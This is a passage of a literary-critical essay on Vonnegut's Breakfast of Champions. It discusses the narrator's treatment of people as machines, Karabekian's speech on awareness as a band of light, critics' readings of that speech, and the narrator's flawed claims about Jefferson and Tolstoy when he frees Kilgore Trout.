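The narrator explains that as he approached fifty, his fellow Americans' decisions enraged him. Then he began to pity them, because he saw that they were trying "to live like people invented in story books." In his view, they shot each other so often because a shooting is a convenient way to end a story, and their government treated their lives as disposable because authors treat "bit-part players" that way. Cordle's *Changing of the Old Guard* quotes a related passage in which the narrator accuses "old-fashioned storytellers" of making people believe that life has leading characters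 and minor characters. He resolves to write a book in which every person is as important as any other. *Now It Can Be Told* does the opposite, with one leading character and everyone else in the universe as an extra.

The narrator's claim that stories cause American violence is not convincing. Governments were wasting soldiers' lives long before most people could read a novel, and the sea pirates in his own history of America did not need storybooks to make them violent. The Midland City hardware store, which sells guns to anybody, probably contributes to more shootings than short stories do. The narrator is more persuasive about how people overlook each other, because it is easy to see one's own life as the story and the waitress only as someone who brings the drinks.

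An April 2026 essay in Splice Today likens Dwayne to billionaires and users of the message board 4chan who think of other people as NPCs, the "non-player characters" that a video game's program controls. The comparison fits in that Dwayne, like people who call others NPCs, exempts himself. But many of those people are presumably just being rude, while Dwayne literally believes that others are machines.

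In a radio interview with Walter James Miller on June 30, 1974, Vonnegut himself made the same complaint about storytelling. According to WNYC's *Kurt Vonnegut on Breakfast of Champions* (2013), he called the division into "major" and "minor" characters unrealistic and said it probably came from a persistent belief in the class system, in which some people matter less than others. In other parts of the conversation, transcribed in The Marginalian's *Kurt Vonnegut on the Writer's Responsibility, the Limitations of the Brain*, he said he had only recently understood that "we are writing myths and our myths are believed", and that writers ought to be more responsible than they are. He thought a lot of damaging material was in circulation and wished some of it were less popular, though he admitted to "First-Amendment schizophrenia" on the subject. Trout comes to much the same conclusion after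 Dwayne bites him.

Peter Messent, another critic in Carden's survey, thinks that Vonnegut failed to write a novel without major and minor characters, because the interest stays with Trout and Dwayne. The plot does stay with them, but the narrator also tells readers what Harry LeSabre fears and what Wayne Hoobler hopes for, which Dwayne never asks them about.

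## Does the speech about awareness overturn the picture of people as machines?

Rabo Karabekian's painting *The Temptation of Saint Anthony* is twenty feet wide and sixteen feet high. Hawaiian Avocado green paint covers all of it except one vertical stripe of dayglo orange reflecting tape on the left. The new arts center in Midland City paid fifty thousand dollars for it, and according to LitCharts' *Chapter 19*, the price outraged the whole town and the narrator. He thought Karabekian had conspired with millionaires "to make poor people feel stupid."

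Karabekian has done nothing to win his listeners' sympathy before the speech. When the novelist Beatrice Keedsler confesses that she doesn't know who Saint Anthony was, he says he doesn't know either and doesn't care. He tells her that truth is some crazy thing his neighbor believes, and that he agrees with it if he wants to make friends. After he insults the town's swimming champion, the waitress Bonnie MacMahon shouts that she has seen better pictures by a five-year-old.

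Karabekian answers that his painting "shows everything about life which truly matters, with nothing left out." The stripe represents an animal's awareness, "the 'I am' to which all messages are sent." A picture of Saint Anthony alone needs one stripe, but it would need a second if a cockroach or a cocktail waitress were near him. Karabekian concludes that "our awareness is all that is alive and maybe sacred in any of us" and calls the rest of a person "dead machinery."

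Karabekian puts a waitress level with a saint, though mentioning her alongside a cockroach sounds like another insult, especially with a waitress standing there. By his count, a Pontiac dealer, a parolee and a mouse each have one stripe of awareness, all the same width.

### The narrator before and after

Just before the speech, the narrator concludes that he is no more sacred than "a Pontiac, a mousetrap, or a South Bend Lathe." In the preface, as Pinsent points out, the narrator promises to keep sacred things while he throws out the junk in his head. He names Armistice Day, *Romeo and Juliet* and all music as sacred, but no people.

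After the speech, the narrator says he came to Midland City "to be born again", and he starts describing everybody in Karabekian's terms. He begins with Kilgore Trout, who is wading through a polluted creek on his way to the Holiday Inn. The blog post *An unwavering band of light* quotes the passage. As a machine, Trout is in a situation that is "complex, tragic and laughable", but his awareness is still an unwavering band of light. The narrator says the same of the core of the "writing meat machine" who is producing the book, and of each person who reads it. When the doorbell rings in his New York apartment, he knows that he will find another band of light behind the door. He also drops the "maybe" from Karabekian's description of awareness as "maybe sacred".

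The narrator still describes people as machines. When Trout joins him and Dwayne in the lounge, he calls the three of them "simple and separate and beautiful" as bands of light but, LitCharts reports, "flabby bags of ancient plumbing and wiring" as machines. He plainly thinks that they are both, although LitCharts takes the bands of light to show that they are not machines.

The critic Charles Nicol, whose review Carden summarizes, also thinks Vonnegut uses the novel to refute his own earlier claim that people are machines. He is partly right. Until the speech, the narrator didn't separate the idea that people are machines from the idea that nothing about them is sacred, and he now gives up the second idea completely. But he still thinks people are machines, and he can do so consistently, because a person can have a sacred core that doesn't cause anything the person does.

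### What awareness does

Karabekian's speech refutes Dwayne's excuse for hitting people, which is that they are unfeeling machines. If Karabekian is right, a person whose jaw Dwayne breaks is aware of the pain. That is a reason not to break it, even if neither Dwayne nor his victim has free will.

Karabekian's speech still needs to say that some of the messages awareness receives hurt. He says that awareness is "unwavering and pure, no matter what preposterous adventure may befall us." If nothing can disturb the only living part of Francine Pefko, Dwayne might reason that breaking her ribs does no harm that counts, because he has damaged only dead machinery. Karabekian may have left out the pain because he thinks it is obvious.

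Karabekian also never says that awareness decides anything. He says the body sends it messages, but he mentions none going the other way. The omission is more striking because the painting is called *The Temptation of Saint Anthony*, and temptation is a familiar case of having to choose. Anthony was an Egyptian hermit whom Christians admire for refusing the demons who tempted him in the desert. Karabekian doesn't know the story, and his stripe shows neither the demons nor the refusal.

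Epiphenomenalism is the view that the body produces consciousness but consciousness has no effects. Thomas Huxley, who defended it in 1874, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to help the engine run. Karabekian doesn't go that far. He calls awareness "immaterial" and does not explain where it comes from. But if his awareness has no effects, it can't be what made him talk about awareness. His lungs and tongue belong to the dead machinery, and they would have given the same speech without any awareness.

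He could reply that awareness has some influence on what people do. That is plausible, but it would not give them free will. Pain may well make a dog pull its paw out of a fire without the dog freely choosing to. So the speech explains why the people in the lounge matter, but it does not address whether they could have acted differently.

Peter Messent (1974), also in Carden's survey, thinks the celebration of awareness is "just one more of Vonnegut's clichés" and that such clichés solve nothing, though he grants that it lets the novel end on a note of affirmation. His complaint that they solve nothing is fair, since Karabekian offers a new truth about life in the room where Dwayne is sitting, but Dwayne takes his from Trout's paperback instead. The charge of cliché is less convincing. The idea that other people have feelings is hardly new, but Dwayne lacks it, and he might have hurt nobody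 if he had believed it.

### A conversion or a joke?

Critics also disagree about whether the narrator's change of heart is serious. Josh Privett (2016), in his essay on The Daily Vonnegut, thinks it is and calls it "a partial return to religion". He has a good deal of evidence: the epigraph comes from the Book of Job, and the narrator uses the evangelical phrase "born again" and writes "God bless Rabo Karabekian!" Privett borrows the term *postsecular* from the scholar John McClure, who uses it for stories in which secular-minded people have a spiritual awakening but don't end up in any existing faith.

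Privett also quotes a speech that Vonnegut gave at Bennington College in 1970, in which he called it "a great swindle of our time" to assume that science had made religion obsolete. But the part of religion Vonnegut wanted to keep was its lessons "about fairness and gentleness", and Karabekian offers no lessons. He describes an immaterial core that sounds like a soul, but no God, commandments or afterlife. The critic Kathryn Hume, whom Langdon quotes in *A self-conscious Kurt Vonnegut* (2014), says that the novel affirms consciousness as sacred "without recourse to religion", which fits the speech better. Privett is right that the narrator no longer thinks a person is only a body. But the narrator had already called a play and all music "sacred", so calling people sacred doesn't make him religious.

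According to Carden, Will Kaufman (1993) thinks Vonnegut is more likely mocking the painter Karabekian's presumptuousness than praising his eloquence, and that the phrase "spiritual climax" is tongue-in-cheek. Kaufman sees Karabekian as complacent because he believes he has found the meaning of life in a single painting. In his reading, Trout is the "walking, talking refutation" of Karabekian, since Trout is as aware as anyone and awareness has only made him bitter. Kaufman argues that awareness is pointless without some idea of how to improve one's situation.

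The scene supports Kaufman in ways that Carden's summary leaves out. Karabekian has just defined truth as what one agrees to in order to make friends, and he then makes friends with a bar full of hostile customers in a few sentences. Bonnie tells him that all he had to do was explain. One drinker says people would like art more if artists explained it more often. The scene seems to make fun of all of them.

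But if Vonnegut is mocking only Karabekian, it is odd that the narrator keeps talking about bands of light long after the painter has stopped. Donald Morse (2000), another critic in Carden's survey, can explain this because he thinks the narrator is himself a parody, a "bungling and inept author" whom readers should not confuse with Vonnegut. The narrator does bungle his physics after he is born again. He calls E=mc² a "flawed equation" because it leaves out awareness, without which, he says, the E, the m and the c could not exist. Somebody did have to write the letters, but the sun was turning mass into energy long before anyone was aware of it.

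Of these readings, Morse's best explains the comedy, but it doesn't show that the speech is wrong, since a bungler can pick up a true belief. Vonnegut may also have thought that the idea was good and that the people who fell for it so quickly were funny.

### Freeing Kilgore Trout

If the narrator has come to think his characters are sacred, he is slow to act on it. He goes on to write Dwayne's attacks, and he doesn't try to do anything for one of his characters until the epilogue.

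The narrator had never controlled his characters completely, and could not even stop the bartender from staring at him. In chapter 19 he blames this on their being "such big animals", with "inertia to overcome", and on the "stale rubberbands" that seem to connect him to them instead of steel wires. According to LitCharts, this inertia begins to undo the idea that people are machines, and Karabekian's speech explains it. But inertia is a property of matter, and a loaded truck is hard to turn even though it has no will of its own. Nor does the speech explain the inertia, because awareness, as Karabekian describes it, doesn't push or resist anything.

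The reviewer in The New York Review of Books has a better argument for the characters' independence. He finds the speech "trite", but thinks it matters that Karabekian, a disagreeable character, escapes his author enough to say something so unexpected. Writers sometimes feel that a character has surprised them. But that surprise happens in the writer's mind, and Vonnegut wrote Karabekian's lines just as he wrote the bartender's stare.

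In the epilogue the narrator drives after Trout, who is hurrying away, and shouts "Whoa!", as if to a horse. LitCharts quotes him introducing himself with the words "I am a novelist, and I created you for use in my books." The phrase "for use" is uncomfortably close to his description of the slaveholders, who "used human beings for machinery".

The narrator tells Trout that he loves him and gives him an apple, "a symbol of wholeness and harmony and nourishment", which Privett sees as a correction of the story of Eden, where the fruit stood for disobedience. But the correction also removes an act of independence, because taking the fruit against orders was the first thing Adam and Eve did on their own, and Trout gets his apple from his maker. The narrator then says that he is approaching fifty and will set all his characters free, as others did "under similar spiritual conditions": "Count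 Tolstoy freed his serfs. Thomas Jefferson freed his slaves."

Jefferson freed only seven of the more than six hundred people he owned, two during his lifetime and five in his will. He let a few others leave without pursuing them. After he died in 1826, his heirs sold about 130 people from Monticello, his plantation, to pay his debts. The claim about Tolstoy is shaky too. In 1856, when he was still in his twenties, he offered his serfs a plan for their freedom, but they suspected a trick and turned it down. Tsar Alexander II abolished serfdom five years later.

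The narrator should have known better about Jefferson. Earlier in the book he calls Jefferson a slave owner and mocks teachers for telling children "evil nonsense" about the founding of the country. Serrai's quotations show that on the same page where he praises Jefferson, he says Americans hunger for symbols that their nation's "great sins" have not poisoned, and the first sin he names is slavery. The novel doesn't make clear whether he has failed to clear this piece of junk out of his head or Vonnegut planted the mistake to make him look foolish.

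The narrator may still be sincere, since people often mean well and get their history wrong. But the mistake makes him a less impressive liberator, and the real Jefferson suits the scene better than the imaginary one. Jefferson freed only a handful of the people he enslaved, and the narrator, who announces that he is freeing everyone, tells only Trout. "For the others, tonight will be a night like any other night," he says in the passage that LitCharts quotes. Like slaves who haven't been told they are free, the other characters will go on living as before.

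Even for Trout, it isn't clear what the freedom consists of. Emancipation lets people act on choices they could already make. Jefferson's slaves had wills of their own, and he used the law and the threat of violence to stop them from doing what they wanted. Trout has no choices except those the narrator writes for him. When a master goes away, the people he owned carry on with their lives, but when the narrator disappears, the novel ends and Trout does nothing more. An author can't give a character agency by announcing it, because the author also writes the character's reply.

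The best evidence that Trout has some agency is that he is ungrateful. He runs from his creator, stares at him in disbelief, and then asks for something he was not offered: "Make me young, make me young, make me young!" This seems to be a desire of his own, but he calls out in the voice of the narrator's father, as a later review in The New York Review of Books recalls, so even this cry comes from the narrator's memory.

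Trout's plea to be made young is also a good reply to Karabekian. Unwavering awareness presumably doesn't age, but Trout is miserable because his body has aged. Hearing that his worn-out body was dead machinery all along would give him little comfort. Morse, in Carden's summary, blames the narrator's failure to help Trout on his being a "single-book author". That can't be right, since the narrator has just mentioned the characters who served him throughout his career.

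Trout's freedom lasted six years. Vonnegut begins *Jailbird* (1979) by saying that Trout is back because he "could not make it on the outside", according to the excerpt in Biblio's *Jailbird*. This blames Trout, although Vonnegut was the one who wanted him back. In the same prologue, according to The New York Review of Books, Vonnegut describes an unfinished story in which his father has become a blubbering nine-year-old in Heaven, and his son begs him to grow up.

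Serrai writes that at the end of *Breakfast of Champions* "nothing seems to be salvageable" except Trout's longing and a drawing of the author with a tear in his eye. He accepts that Karabekian is speaking in good faith, and hears an echo of the poet Walt Whitman's celebrations of the self, but says that the speech's listeners ignore it. In fact the drinkers love it. He would have a stronger case if he said that their approval changes nothing, since the speech doesn't protect anyone from Dwayne or make Trout any happier.

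Serrai himself later decides that it would be "not completely correct" to call the novel desperate. He finds signs of hope outside the cocktail lounge. One is Wayne Hoobler, who keeps adapting to whatever he has to. Another is Eddie Key, a Black descendant of the man who wrote the national anthem, who drives the emergency vehicle that comes for Dwayne's victims. Eddie has a flag stuck to his windshield, and he quietly says, "still wavin', man", which answers the question in the anthem about whether the flag is still waving. He and Wayne are both doing something, which the band of light never does.

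Karabekian returns to the subject as the narrator of *Bluebeard* (1987), where he talks about his soul and his meat instead of light and machinery. Quotewise reproduces an exchange in which he says he hopes the two are separate, because "I would hate to be responsible for what my meat does."
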